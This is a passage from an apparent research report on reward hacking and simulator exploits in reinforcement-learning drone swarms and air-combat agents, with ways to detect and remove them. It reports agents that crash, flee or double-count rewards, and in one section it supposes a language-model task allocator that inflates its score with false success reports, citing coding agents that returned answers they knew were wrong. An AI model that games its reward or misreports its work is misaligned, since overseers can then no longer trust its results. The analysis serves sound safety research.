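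A similar reward may also have affected the study's main comparison. To show the value of the two-level system, Selmonaj and colleagues trained an ordinary single-level policy, which did much worse. Its reward included 0.1 for every step spent more than 13 km from opponents. With a discount factor of 0.95, collecting this reward indefinitely is worth $0.1/(1 - 0.95) = 2$, as much as the best possible kill. The policy may therefore have had little incentive to fight. The researchers attribute the difference to their two-level design and don't describe how the ordinary policy behaved.

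Selmonaj and colleagues wanted the fight reward to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the printed formula gives a larger reward for a kill when the agent has less ammunition left. Taken literally, it rewards agents for wasting shots before a kill. They don't report that agents did this, and the formula may just contain a misprint.

Finally, they watched recorded battles and saw aircraft using the fight policy flee and even leave the map, for example when their team greatly outnumbered its opponents. They say this could count as a failure and suspect that the agents had too little training in lopsided battles. Another possibility is that with many teammates and few targets, each agent had little chance of a kill and still risked getting hit.

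### Drones that track other drones

There is even less evidence from drone swarms. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Valianti, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) simulated two or four drones searching a 50 by 50 metre square for two unauthorised, or "rogue", drones. Each searching drone could detect intruders within 5 metres. An episode lasted 30 steps, and the team's score was the number of intruders in view, added up over all steps.

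The researchers compared a team reward with a difference reward, which pays each drone only for intruders that no other drone can see. They trained for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 20 times:

| Drones | Team reward | Difference reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.28 (64.9%) | 33.96 (72.8%) | 46.67 |
| 4 | 37.55 (80.5%) | 44.20 (94.8%) | 46.65 |

The best possible score comes from a planner that knows the intruders' paths in advance, so learners can't be expected to match it. The advantage of the difference reward nearly doubled with four drones, from 3.7 to 6.7 points. Valianti and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, which gets harder as the team grows. Maps of the drones' movements also showed that they searched the area more effectively with the difference reward.

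The study doesn't report idle drones, and the lower scores alone don't show that any agents were lazy. A drone could hover, since standing still was one of the nine moves available, but searching the wrong place would lower the team's score just as much.

The simulation also leaves little room for other kinds of exploit. Its designers barred moves that would take a drone outside the area. The drones are points that jump up to 3 metres at a time, and nothing in the equations stops two of them from occupying the same place, so the absence of collisions from the results does not show whether these policies would cause them. Valianti and colleagues plan to test their methods on real drones.

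### Why there are so few cases

First-hand reports of drones learning to hover, circle, stay close to a boundary or crash into each other seem to be rare. This is weak evidence that the behaviour itself is rare, because researchers seldom publish the failures they fixed.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same air-combat system, mentions that a standard learning system showed "very poor performance" and explicitly omits the results. The 2025 paper includes such a comparison but still doesn't describe what the failed agents did.

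More often, readers can only infer the failures from the final design. Pope and colleagues describe how experts, including a former pilot, watched recorded fights and adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. Between two versions of one policy, the team added a penalty for getting too close, meant to stop the agent from overshooting its target, which it had probably done before. The team also added an altitude penalty to the policy that switched between the other three, because switching could lead the aircraft too low even though each of the three had learned to avoid the ground on its own. In the air-combat study by Selmonaj and colleagues, the scripted opponents occasionally flee at random so that they don't get trapped in circles, which the researchers had probably seen happen.

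These traces are ambiguous because a careful designer may add a penalty before anything goes wrong. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game, but they give no examples from the trials.

Military programmes have further reasons not to report unintended behaviour. The laboratory's full report to DARPA on AlphaDogfight is unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only". The Air Force's training manual restricts the release of training results about the tactical capabilities or deficiencies of weapons systems. That rule covers flying exercises, but a description of how a fighter's software fails would be sensitive for the same reason.

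## Which exploits are likely when a drone swarm is trained on assigned tasks?

Few cases have been reported, so the best evidence about exploits in drone swarms comes from the reward formulas that researchers publish. Before any drone is trained, a reader can work out from a formula which behaviour would score well, but not whether training would find it. A loophole identified this way is an inference until someone observes drones using it.

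### From an order to a weighted sum

Suppose an operator tells a swarm to search an area, keep contact and avoid collisions. The training algorithm needs a single number at every time step, so the designer picks something measurable for each instruction, gives it a weight and adds everything up:

$$r = w_1 (\text{new cells seen}) + w_2 (\text{drones in contact}) - w_3 (\text{pairs too close})$$

Much of the order's meaning is lost when it is turned into a sum of rewards and penalties. A prohibition becomes a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. If a new cell earns 1 point and an unsafe approach loses 5, drones maximize their score by accepting an unsafe approach whenever it brings six extra cells, although no operator agreed to that trade. For "keep contact", only the total time out of contact counts, so a hundred separate one-second gaps lose as many points as one gap of a hundred seconds.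 An operator might not notice the short gaps but could lose the mission during the long one. The sum also leaves out anything the operator took for granted, such as that the drones should come home.

Designers often find the weights by trial and error. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), for example, describes tuning them in a pilot phase. Weights found this way suit the simulator used for tuning, and they probably guard best against the unwanted behaviour that appeared there.

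The reward condition can also be looser than the instruction. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025) trains drone networks to withstand denial-of-service attacks, and rewards a drone for contact at each step if it has a link to the swarm's leader or to the ground station. As written, this rule would give a swarm the full contact reward even if its leader had flown out of the ground station's range and the operator was receiving nothing. The designer could instead reward a drone only when an unbroken chain of links connects it to the ground, but the drone would then lose reward because of gaps several links away that it can't see, which makes learning harder.

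Another option is to reward only the final outcome. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) did this with two racing drones, which earned reward only for finishing a lap before the opponent. They learned fast flight and racing tactics without any reward for speed, and the policies worked on real drones. But one drone wins a race even when both fly badly, while an untrained search team may find nothing, and so earn no reward, for thousands of episodes. Designers of search missions therefore usually go back to weighted reward terms.

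### A reconnaissance reward, term by term

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, trained three simulated drones to map a grid of 50 by 50 cells while their radio links kept dropping out. All three received the same reward:

$$r_t = 0.4\,(\text{new cells} - c) - 0.02\,(\text{overlaps}) - 0.8\,(\text{close pairs})$$

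The first term counts each cell once for the whole swarm, which closes the most obvious loophole of collecting reward twice for the same ground. However, the stated goal was a map that is both accurate and complete, and this term rewards only completeness. A single noisy reading of a cell gets the same reward as a careful one, so the term gives the drones no incentive to slow down or go back.

The constant $c$ is meant to discourage stalling, but it probably does very little. Each drone's battery lasts exactly 1,000 steps, which is also the length of an episode, so almost every flight incurs the same total penalty, which gives the swarm little reason to prefer one policy over another. The penalty could matter if the swarm finished early by completing the map, but average coverage was only 91%. The discount factor of 0.99 does more to discourage stalling.

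As printed, the overlap term penalizes only cells that two drones both see for the first time in the same step. This is narrower than Karakasis and Saad's description, which says the term discourages drones from revisiting areas their peers have covered. A drone that crosses ground a teammate mapped ten steps earlier receives no penalty. Even when an overlap counts, the penalty is small, since two drones that discover a cell together still earn the team 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38. The main deterrent to revisiting is that it earns no reward, which may be enough while there is still unseen ground nearby.

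The closeness term subtracts 0.8 points at each step for every pair of drones within a safety distance. This equals the value of two new cells, so a one-step near miss raises the total if it brings three cells the swarm would otherwise have missed. The penalty is the same for a near miss and a direct hit. The trained swarm averaged 8.7 collisions per episode, and the drones kept flying afterwards. If each collision involved one pair for one step, the team lost about 7 points in total, compared with the roughly 910 points it gained for covering 91% of the map. Because collisions don't end the episode, the drones can't escape anything by crashing, but this design also leaves collisions with only a small penalty.

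A drone can fly into the edge of the map at full speed and slide along it without penalty, because the simulator clips any position outside the arena back to the boundary. A real drone would leave the area. Karakasis and Saad call their work a proof of concept and don't report drones using this exploit.

### A reward for restoring contact

A swarm that loses many drones can split into groups that are out of radio range of each other. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, trained drones to reconnect such groups. They used 20 drones in training, and the same policy reconnected swarms of up to 500 in every test.

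The main reward arrives when all survivors form a single network. The episode then ends, so the connection has to last only one step, a tenth of a second. In the simulator, a link works perfectly up to 120 metres and not at all beyond, so the quickest solution leaves some drones at the edge of their range, where a gust of wind could break the network. The designer could require the connection to hold for ten seconds, but this would make success rarer, and Lin and colleagues already describe it as too rare to learn from without help.

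That help is an imitation bonus. A second network estimates the probability $D$ that a drone's movement came from an expert demonstration, and the drone receives $-\log(1 - D)$ with a weight of 0.1. The bonus is never negative, and at $D = 0.5$ it adds about 0.07 per step until the episode ends, so by itself it rewards the drones for not finishing. A small penalty per step and a bonus for fast reconnection encourage them to finish sooner.

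When Lin and colleagues removed all the time-related rewards, 100-drone swarms reconnected in only 45% of cases and 500-drone swarms in 33%. Drones with a reason to linger could produce these low rates, but so could weaker guidance towards the goal, and the results don't show what the unsuccessful drones were doing. Removing the time rewards and the imitation bonus together would help distinguish the two explanations.

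The spacing penalty is better designed than a fixed penalty because it grows as drones get closer. The policy averaged 0.16 collisions per drone in large swarms. One older, hand-written method averaged slightly fewer, 0.13, but reconnected the swarm in only 47% of cases. Drones also avoid collisions if they never meet, so the collision count alone is a poor measure of how well a method works.

### Four drones and ten targets

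An invented mission shows how such loopholes interact. Four drones search an area with ten targets. The team earns 5 points for each detection and loses 0.1 points per drone at every step. If drones collide, the team loses 10 points and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode runs until its time limit.

The designer means the ten targets to be worth 50 points. But suppose the software pays each drone for its own first sighting of each target. The team can then earn

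$$4 \times 10 \times 5 = 200.$$

Suppose four drones can search the whole area in 100 steps if each takes a quarter. They find all ten targets and earn a total reward of 50. If they fly in a tight convoy instead, they search only one quarter in that time and find 2.5 targets on average, but all four drones receive the reward for each target, so the total is still 50. The reward therefore no longer favors spreading out. If the drones can also see where a teammate has found a target, they earn even more by flying straight there, because a known target is quicker to reach than an unknown one.

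The repair is to pay once per target, whoever sees it. This has several costs:

- A second look now earns nothing, although real sensors make mistakes and an operator may want confirmation. Paying 1 point for one confirmation by another drone would fix this and raise the maximum to 60.
- The software has to know that two sightings are of the same target. A simulator knows this for free. A real swarm has to work it out from two uncertain positions.
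- Somebody has to get the 5 points. If the finder gets them all, two drones may race for the same target. If all four share them, a drone can hover in a corner and still collect.

Evidence from drone networks favours rewarding drones individually, at least for learning. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that individual and shared rewards both worked at first, but that training with a shared reward failed to converge when the grid got larger. *Collaborative Target Search with a Visual Drone Swarm* (2022) used a shared reward, giving every drone 5 points when any one of them reached the target.

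The second loophole is in the step charge. Four drones together lose 0.4 points per step. With 200 steps left and $G$ points still to be gained, flying on beats crashing only if

$$G - 200 \times 0.4 > -10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad G > 70.$$

Fixing only the double counting makes this worse. Once each target is rewarded only once, the team can gain at most 50, so with 200 steps left it should crash even if it is certain to find all ten targets. Flying on can score higher than crashing only when fewer than 150 steps remain. After this fix, a swarm that had worked, if greedily, might start crashing on take-off.

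If the designer uses the repair mentioned earlier and penalizes a crashing team for the steps it skips, the penalty for a crash with 200 steps left is 10 + 80 = 90, which is worse than finding nothing. With 400 steps left, the penalty is 170, more than three times the mission's maximum total reward. Untrained drones crash often, so they may learn to keep well apart before they learn to search.

Dropping the per-step penalty may be better. In a mission of fixed length, every surviving team receives the same total, so the penalty only encourages crashing. If the mission can end early, though, removing the penalty gives the drones less reason to hurry.

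The designer could also let the surviving drones keep flying after a crash. In "Collaborative Target Search with a Visual Drone Swarm", the episode ends only when all the drones have crashed. In the invented mission, this would work only if a crashed drone kept losing 0.1 points per step. Otherwise, a drone with 200 steps left could crash on purpose, taking a 10-point penalty to avoid losing 20 points.

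*DSSE* (Castanares, de Abreu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which a drone swarm searches for a shipwrecked person. In early experiments, the penalty was 1,000 points for leaving the grid and about 2,000 for an unsuccessful search, so the drones learned to leave at once, taking the smaller penalty. The designers raised the penalty for leaving to 100,000. They also set the collision penalty higher than the penalty for not finding the person, so that drones wouldn't learn to crash instead.

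The published reward table doesn't quite match this account. It lists the same reward of −100,000 for leaving, colliding and running out of time. A swarm that is likely to fail would then lose nearly the same amount however the episode ended, and only the 1 point it earns per move would favour staying.

The table may also allow double counting. Searching a cell with a 20% chance of holding the person earns a reward of 2,000, and no rule in the description lowers that reward after an unsuccessful search. Five searches of the same empty cell would earn 10,000, as much as the largest possible reward for finding the person. The paper's text gives amounts a hundred times smaller, which would make the incentive to repeat searches much weaker, and Castanares and colleagues don't report this behavior.

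A more recent reward for a single drone has a similar flaw. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the drone receives 2 for reaching the goal, 0.16 for leaving the area, 0.08 for crashing and −1 for running out of time. If only these final rewards are counted, a drone with less than a 39% chance of reaching the goal in time scores better by flying out of the area.

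None of this applies when a drone can expect more reward by continuing to fly. *SkyDreamer* (2025) trains a racing drone with rewards for progress and for passing gates, but no penalty for hitting a gate. It reports that such penalties hindered learning and that losing the reward from the rest of the race was enough of a deterrent.

### How plausible is each exploit?

Simulated drones have shown a behavior similar to waiting at the boundary. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response* (Chandra and Ng, 2026) describes two drones trained to watch fires. Touching a fire ended the episode. Before the researchers made the task harder in stages, the drones hugged the walls throughout training, probably because no fire could reach them there. The reward also includes a penalty for flying near the edge.

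Other terms in that reward might encourage drones to circle. A cell's reward drops to zero after a visit and then grows back, and a drone gets a bonus for moving more than 0.75 units in a step, so a drone could collect both by flying around the same few cells. Chandra and Ng report repeated passes around the fire, which is what they wanted, but it would be hard to tell from the path alone whether a drone was patrolling or exploiting the reward.

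Drones sometimes fly in loops that gain them little or nothing, which suggests that they are stuck rather than exploiting the reward. In *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025), a drone looking for weeds sometimes flew back and forth between north and south without making progress. The researchers suspect that the penalty for revisiting covered ground was too low. They also warn that a larger penalty per step could make the drone land too early and miss weeds. *Breaking the Pre-Planning Barrier* (2025) reports similar loops among data-collecting drones and adds a rule that detects and penalises them.

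A whole swarm can also be idle. In *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms* (2025), drones share a reward for delivering a message and are penalized for moving. The designers note that if the delivery reward is too low, the best policy is for every drone to stay passive. They therefore calculated the reward from a starting position that requires a lot of movement.

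If a simulator doesn't model downwash, the air that rotors push downward, drones may learn to fly directly above one another, but only if the task draws several of them to one spot. Tracking a vehicle from above could do this. Mapping mostly doesn't, because drones above one another see the same cells. Designers can add downwash to the simulator, but agents may then learn to use it. Joglekar, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Drone Soccer*, modelled downwash and trained a drone to dribble a ball with it.

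Private signalling through movement is the most speculative candidate. The closest evidence is in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026), where four drones that learned together avoided each other almost perfectly by settling on different lines around the track. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. The original four had learned a private division of the track, but nothing suggests they were signalling. Signalling is harder to learn than dividing the track because a signal brings no reward until another drone responds to it.

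Some swarms are designed to use a private code. Karakasis and Saad's drones, for example, exchange lists of numbers whose meaning they learn in training. A replacement drone from a separate training run probably couldn't interpret most of these lists, even with a perfect radio link.

The ranking below is a judgement. Each confidence level is an estimate of how likely training is to produce the exploit if its condition holds, inferred from the most similar case and from how much the agents would have to discover.

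| Rank | Exploit | Condition it needs | Nearest documented case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crashing or leaving early | Flying on is expected to score worse than ending the episode | Search drones that left the grid at once (Castanares and colleagues) | High |
| 2 | Double-counted detections | The same target or cell pays repeatedly | StarCraft teams that farmed recharging shields | High |
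| 3 | Reliance on a scripted enemy's habits | Enemies or targets follow fixed rules in training | StarCraft policies that won without seeing the battle | High |
| 4 | Idle vehicles | Shared reward, with moving costly or risky | Slower aircraft that earned less under a shared reward | Medium |
| 5 | Waiting at the boundary | Danger in the middle, or targets that gather at the edge | Wildfire drones that hugged the walls (Chandra and Ng) | Medium |
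| 6 | Stacking in unmodelled downwash | No downwash in the simulator, and a task that draws drones to one spot | No case with learned policies; flight tests show that the disturbance is real | Medium for tracking, low for mapping |
| 7 | Private signalling through movement | One drone knows something that the others need and can't receive by radio | Racing drones with a private division of the track (Geles and colleagues) | Low |

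Leaving the area and seeing a target twice rank highest because a single drone can do either by chance and is rewarded almost immediately. A random policy does one or the other in its first few episodes. Drones can come to rely on scripted habits without discovering anything, since any policy fits the opponents it trains against. For example, a shipwrecked person in DSSE who drifts to the edge of the grid stays near the corner until the episode ends, so drones could learn to look there, which would raise their score in the simulator but not help them find people at sea.

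Idle vehicles rank lower because the evidence is indirect.

### Flight control and task assignment

Most real systems would divide control of the swarm instead of using one network for everything. A flight controller sets speeds or rotor commands many times per second. A higher layer assigns which drone searches, which tracks and which relays messages, and when. This second job is called swarm tasking, and it can have its own policy.

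The flight policy and the task allocator are open to different exploits. A flight policy can exploit any error in the physics engine, including walls that let fast bodies through and air that never moves. An allocator that only chooses from a list of assignments such as "drone 3, search sector B" can't learn box surfing or strange twitches, but it can still count a target twice, favour quick tasks if the score counts completed tasks, or learn a scripted enemy's fixed patterns.

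*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes a learned allocator that decides which of 50 attacking drones each of four defensive weapons should engage. Fixed rules handle aiming and firing. The reward is zero until a drone hits one of three protected zones, and then it is minus the drone's explosive power times the zone's value.

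This reward closes some loopholes. It gives no points for shooting drones down, so the allocator can't raise its score by seeking extra kills, and it has no per-step penalty that the allocator could avoid by ending the episode early. But it also leaves out where wreckage lands, how much ammunition the defence uses and any damage outside the three zones, so the allocator has no incentive to account for these things even if they matter.

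The attackers' predictability is the larger weakness. They follow precomputed routes regardless of what the defence does, and they all start in a narrow strip along one side of the map. An allocator could learn to keep the weapons turned that way without penalty, and doing so would improve its results in the tests against a rule-based method. Palmas reports that the learned allocator allowed less damage than that method. The comparison is fair for these attacks, but it doesn't show what would happen if the attackers came from behind or adapted.

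The layers aren't completely separate. If the allocator trains on top of a full simulator, it may learn that certain orders trigger useful errors in the lower layer. Suppose two drones sometimes pass through each other when they swap sectors at full speed. The allocator has no information about contact forces, but it can learn that ordering a swap gets the drones into position sooner. Lockheed Martin's team had a related problem in AlphaDogfight, where switching between safe policies could take the aircraft too low.

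If an allocator trains in a simplified simulator where drones reach any sector in one step, it can send them back and forth across the map with no penalty for distance. This is also an environment exploit, although the simulator lacks a rule about travel time rather than physics in the usual sense.

### When a planner or a language model assigns the tasks

A conventional planner uses search rather than learning. It looks for the assignment that scores highest under a hand-written model, which makes it very good at finding reward exploits. Given the faulty detection rule from the four-drone mission, it would schedule four visits to every target on its first run, but the operator can read the plan and see the problem. A planner also can't use a physics error that its model leaves out, and it can't plan a crash unless crashing is among its options.

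Language models are used mainly to translate an operator's intentions into swarm commands. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes this translation as a heavy burden on the operator and tries to move it to a model. This layer may then no longer need a weighted sum, so less of the operator's meaning may be lost. For example, a model can interpret "keep contact" as contact with the person giving the order.

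The typical errors are different too. The same paper warns that search and rescue can't tolerate hallucinations, in which a model invents facts. Sending a drone to a sector that doesn't exist is a mistake but not an exploit, because it doesn't raise any measured reward. A model with fixed weights also doesn't run millions of missions and keep the behaviors that scored well.

A model that assigns tasks to the drones can exploit a score that it can see. If the system counts a sector as searched when the model reports it as searched, the model can raise the count just by writing a report. No published swarm case shows this. The nearest evidence is Vaid's coding agents, which returned an answer they could tell was wrong, because a faulty test accepted it. A task-assigning model that reads its own past reports, labelled as successes, would be in a similar position.

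*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six language models on four types of swarm mission and concluded that the models need a separate execution layer. This layer lets the model act only through predefined commands with checked inputs, and gives it the drones' observed state. Observed positions are harder to fake than a written report, so this should also make false claims of success more difficult, although the paper focuses on reliability.

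*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The system interprets the mission occasionally and reassigns batches of about four tasks much more often. It completed 72.6 tasks in a complex setting, compared with 31.3 for the next-best method.

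Formal rules can treat "always" as a strict requirement instead of a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, but they have loopholes too. A swarm satisfies the rule "after every sighting, send a second drone to confirm" if it never sights anything. If the language model that assigns tasks were trained to maximise the number completed, it would favour ten easy tasks over one difficult rescue. It would then be prone to the same reward exploits as any other allocator trained by reinforcement learning, though much better able to explain its choices.

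## How can such exploits be found and removed before a swarm flies?

A drone that slips through thin walls in a simulator will hit them outdoors, but exploits of the reward or of an opponent carry over more easily to real flight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. This exploit would work just as well over a real town. A manoeuvre that fools an opponent's software keeps working as long as the opponent uses that software.

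An exploit that fails on hardware can still do harm, because the policy learned it instead of the intended behaviour. A drone that relied on passing through a wall in simulation may never have learned to fly around it.

### What happens on real drones

Recent multi-drone policies have mostly transferred well. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) reports that five drones flew indoors and outdoors without a collision, despite wind and changing light. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuers surrounded a target outdoors without colliding, although they got its position from shared estimates rather than detecting it themselves. *CrazyMARL* (2025) trained small quadrotors to carry a load together. Their position-holding error was 0.077 m in a 3.5 m/s wind and 0.064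 m without wind.

These policies evidently did not depend much on errors in their simulators. But researchers choose which policies to fly, and would rarely pick one that passed through walls in simulation. The flights are also weak evidence about reward exploits, which don't have to cause a crash.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* reports that two kinds of drone-racing policy flew without crashing in simulation, but both crashed on hardware. Average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 m/s for drones trained alone with a reward for progress, and by 0.43 m/s for drones trained against an opponent. Both kinds used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware, so the training task probably explains why the second gap was smaller, though the comparison rests on only three races per track.

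Tactics transferred too. One drone with a narrow lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its opponent into the frame. But the competitively trained policy's performance depended on its opponent. In three races against a policy that had transferred badly and flew erratically, it crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead. A swarm could have the same problem if one damaged drone flies in a way its teammates never encountered in training.

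The closest example of a physics exploit nearing hardware involves a robotic fish. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a policy that controlled the motor directly commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The researchers argue that a policy will exploit whatever its simulator cannot penalise, but they never ran this policy on the fish, so its failure on hardware is a prediction.

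Some simulator bugs hardly matter. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports an error in its simulator that was found only after the policy had successfully intercepted targets in flight. The policy did only slightly worse in simulation once the error was fixed.

### Measuring the mission separately

The reward curves in the StarCraft experiments looked healthy, so the shield farming went unnoticed until somebody watched the battles. Plotting the win rate as well would have exposed it, since Zawalski and colleagues saw the win rate fall while the return rose. "Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends logging real task measures separately from the reward. For a search swarm, these could include distinct targets found, the longest loss of contact, collisions and battery charge at landing. They should be computed from the simulator's true state, because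 if the log shares code with the reward, a bug that counts the same target twice will affect both.

Mission measures do not reveal exploits that achieve the measured result. The StarCraft teams that handed their units to the built-in AI did win, so their win rate looked fine. A measure also becomes less useful once designers use it to choose policies, because they are then optimising it too.

Movement statistics can show that something has changed, but in those that Baker and colleagues recorded, box surfing appeared only as a slight rise in box movement. They note that total distance doesn't show direction, and that good statistics will become harder to design as simulated worlds grow. A count of how often agents pushed themselves along without touching the floor would have caught surfing at once, but somebody would have had to think of surfing before writing it.

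For drones, general statistics such as time spent at the edge of the map, distance between neighbours and the share of commands at full power are easy to record. They are mainly useful for choosing which flights to watch.

### Watching the flights

Replays are the best way to catch behaviour that nobody thought to measure, but people can watch only a few. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, 50 randomly chosen replays will show it with a probability of

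$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39,$$

and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Viewers can improve their chances by picking the episodes with the highest reward, the oddest statistics or a sudden jump in either.

Human reviewers can also misread what they see. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Anyone reviewing a swarm should therefore look from several angles, display the shapes the engine uses for collisions, and slow the replay around moments of contact.

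### Checking the physics

Some errors break rules that software can check at every time step. Let $E_t$ be the total energy of motion and height, and $W_t$ the work that motors, wind and other outside forces do during the step. Apart from a small tolerance $\delta$ and any energy released by springs, the simulation should satisfy

$$E_{t+1} - E_t \le W_t + \delta.$$

This test would flag the 1 kg body that left a virtual spring faster than it arrived, because the body gained about 7 J with no physical source. The software can also log the deepest overlap between bodies, how far each body moves per step compared with the thickness of the thinnest wall, and every warning about resets or dropped contacts.

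An energy check does not catch rules missing from the simulator. Box surfing would have passed, because the agent's own push supplied the energy. A simulator that leaves the air beneath a hovering drone undisturbed would pass too. The check also flags harmless errors, so each alarm needs a follow-up. "Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests testing whether a scripted policy can reproduce impossible behaviour. If it can, engineers can study the bug without a learning agent.

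Similar checks exist for simulators that are neural networks. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested whether a four-legged robot's predicted joint angles changed as its predicted joint speeds implied. The test ranked some groups of simulators well by accuracy, but it did not work as an alarm while a simulator was running.

### Trying a second simulator

A trick that depends on one engine's errors should stop working in another. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which a policy trained in one simulator flew 100 trajectories in a second, Gazebo, with the PX4 autopilot software. The penalty for missing the commanded velocity differed by 13.2% between the two, and the worst intrusion into an obstacle was 97.1 mm. On a real quadrotor, the policy reached all 12 goals, with an intrusion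 of up to 8 cm on one of the 12 legs. The Gazebo test gave a good estimate of the safety margin to add during training, at least for this one aircraft.

Singh's results show why checking the training simulator's accuracy is not enough. He fine-tuned 18 copies of a published learned simulator on data from a MuJoCo model of the robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But policies trained in 13 of them failed in the MuJoCo model, whereas the original had produced policies that walked. The study covers one robot and one gait, and includes no hardware tests.

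Success in the training simulator does not prove that its physics is sound either. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) describes policies that completed tasks with badly modelled jointed objects by repeatedly applying force to counteract the errors.

A failure in the second simulator can be a false alarm. Morgenstein, Masetty and Welch (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, note that settings fitted to one simulator may not carry over to another, because the solvers differ. A policy may therefore fail because the second simulator models the robot poorly. Passing is not conclusive either, since both simulators may leave out downwash, and a reward exploit will score well in both if they use the same reward code.

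As an easier first test, engineers can rerun the same simulator with a time step a tenth as long. Tunnelling, where objects pass through each other between time steps, should become much rarer, but exploits that rely on missing rules will remain. Kaup and colleagues report that Gazebo also lets users switch between the ODE, Bullet, Simbody and DART physics engines, although they rate its support for multi-agent learning as limited.

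### Changing the other agents

Replacing one drone with a copy that hovers in place shows how much the team depends on it. If the mission result stays the same, the drone may have been idle or a useful spare. Repeating the test with a second drone also replaced can help distinguish the two. A team of 20 needs 20 tests to replace each drone once and 190 more to replace every pair. Swapping in a drone from a separate training run tests whether the team relies on conventions shared only by drones that trained together.

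Drones also need to be tested against opponents that are still racing. When its opponent had already crashed, the racing policy cut its top speed from 9.9 to 8.7 m/s and passed the final gate at 5.4 m/s instead of 8.3 m/s. Slowing down was sensible because the drone no longer had to hurry, but it means that a test against a passive opponent shows little about how the drone flies in a close race.

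Training an adversary against the finished policy is a more demanding test, and it exposed the runner that fell over and KataGo's weakness to rings. A search swarm has no opponent, but the adversary could control the wind, the radio dropouts or the path of a target. It needs realistic limits, or it can win by making the wind too strong for any drone to fly. Its wins also need the physics checks above, because it can exploit the simulator too. If it finds nothing, that only rules out attacks it could find with the computing power it had, so a test report should state how much was used.

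### Limiting what a policy can do

Once designers know of an exploit, or can guess at one, they can try to make it impossible instead of expensive. With a fixed penalty, training maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi)$, where $J$ is the expected mission reward, $C$ the expected number of violations and $\lambda$ the price of each. A constrained method instead solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

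often by raising $\lambda$ for as long as violations exceed the limit $d$. More mission reward then cannot buy more violations.

How well the constraint prevents collisions depends on what $C$ measures. If $C$ is an average, a limit of 0.01 collisions per flight still allows a collision in one flight out of a hundred. If $C$ counts only the collisions the simulator detects, a drone can pass through a teammate undetected without violating the constraint. A separate safety controller that overrides dangerous commands can enforce a limit at each moment, but it also needs accurate positions.

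Researchers can also give the policy fewer ways to move. The robotic-fish researchers let their policy set only a handful of parameters of a swimming motion, so the simulator only had to be accurate for the motions those parameters can produce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, similarly used a policy for teams of two ground vehicles that chose simple actions such as "go forward 0.2 m", which a controller on each vehicle carried out using feedback. Such a policy can still exploit errors in the reward, as can a task allocator that picks from a list.

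Fixing those errors requires a better reward, which designers can test before any training. They can script a few bad policies, such as crashing on take-off, flying in convoy or hovering in a corner, and compare their scores with that of a simple search that does the task as intended. If a bad policy scores higher, the reward needs work. Each script takes only a few episodes to run, so designers can keep the scripts and rerun them after every change. The scripts cover only bad behaviour that someone has imagined or already seen.

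An agent gains less from relying on any one agent's habits when it trains with varied opponents and partners. The racing researchers expect that combining more randomisation in training with adaptation during flight would reduce their drones' crashes with unfamiliar opponents, but they have not tested this. Opponents trained with the same algorithm may still share a blind spot, as both sides did in KataGo's self-play.

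### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation varies simulator properties, such as mass, friction or motor strength, between training episodes. This can make a trick that needs exact conditions too unreliable to be worth using.

It doesn't always do so. Suppose a trick works in a fraction $q$ of the settings, gains $g$ when it works and costs $l$ when it fails. It still pays on average if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l.$$

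If an exploit gains 10 when it works and loses 2 when it fails, using it raises the average reward as long as it works more than one time in six. A policy with memory could do even better by testing the conditions early in an episode and using the exploit only where it works.

Randomisation also cannot vary something the simulator leaves out, so it did not prevent box surfing. The more varied hide-and-seek arenas produced more stages of strategy, including surfing, so variety may help agents find an exploit by giving them more situations to explore.

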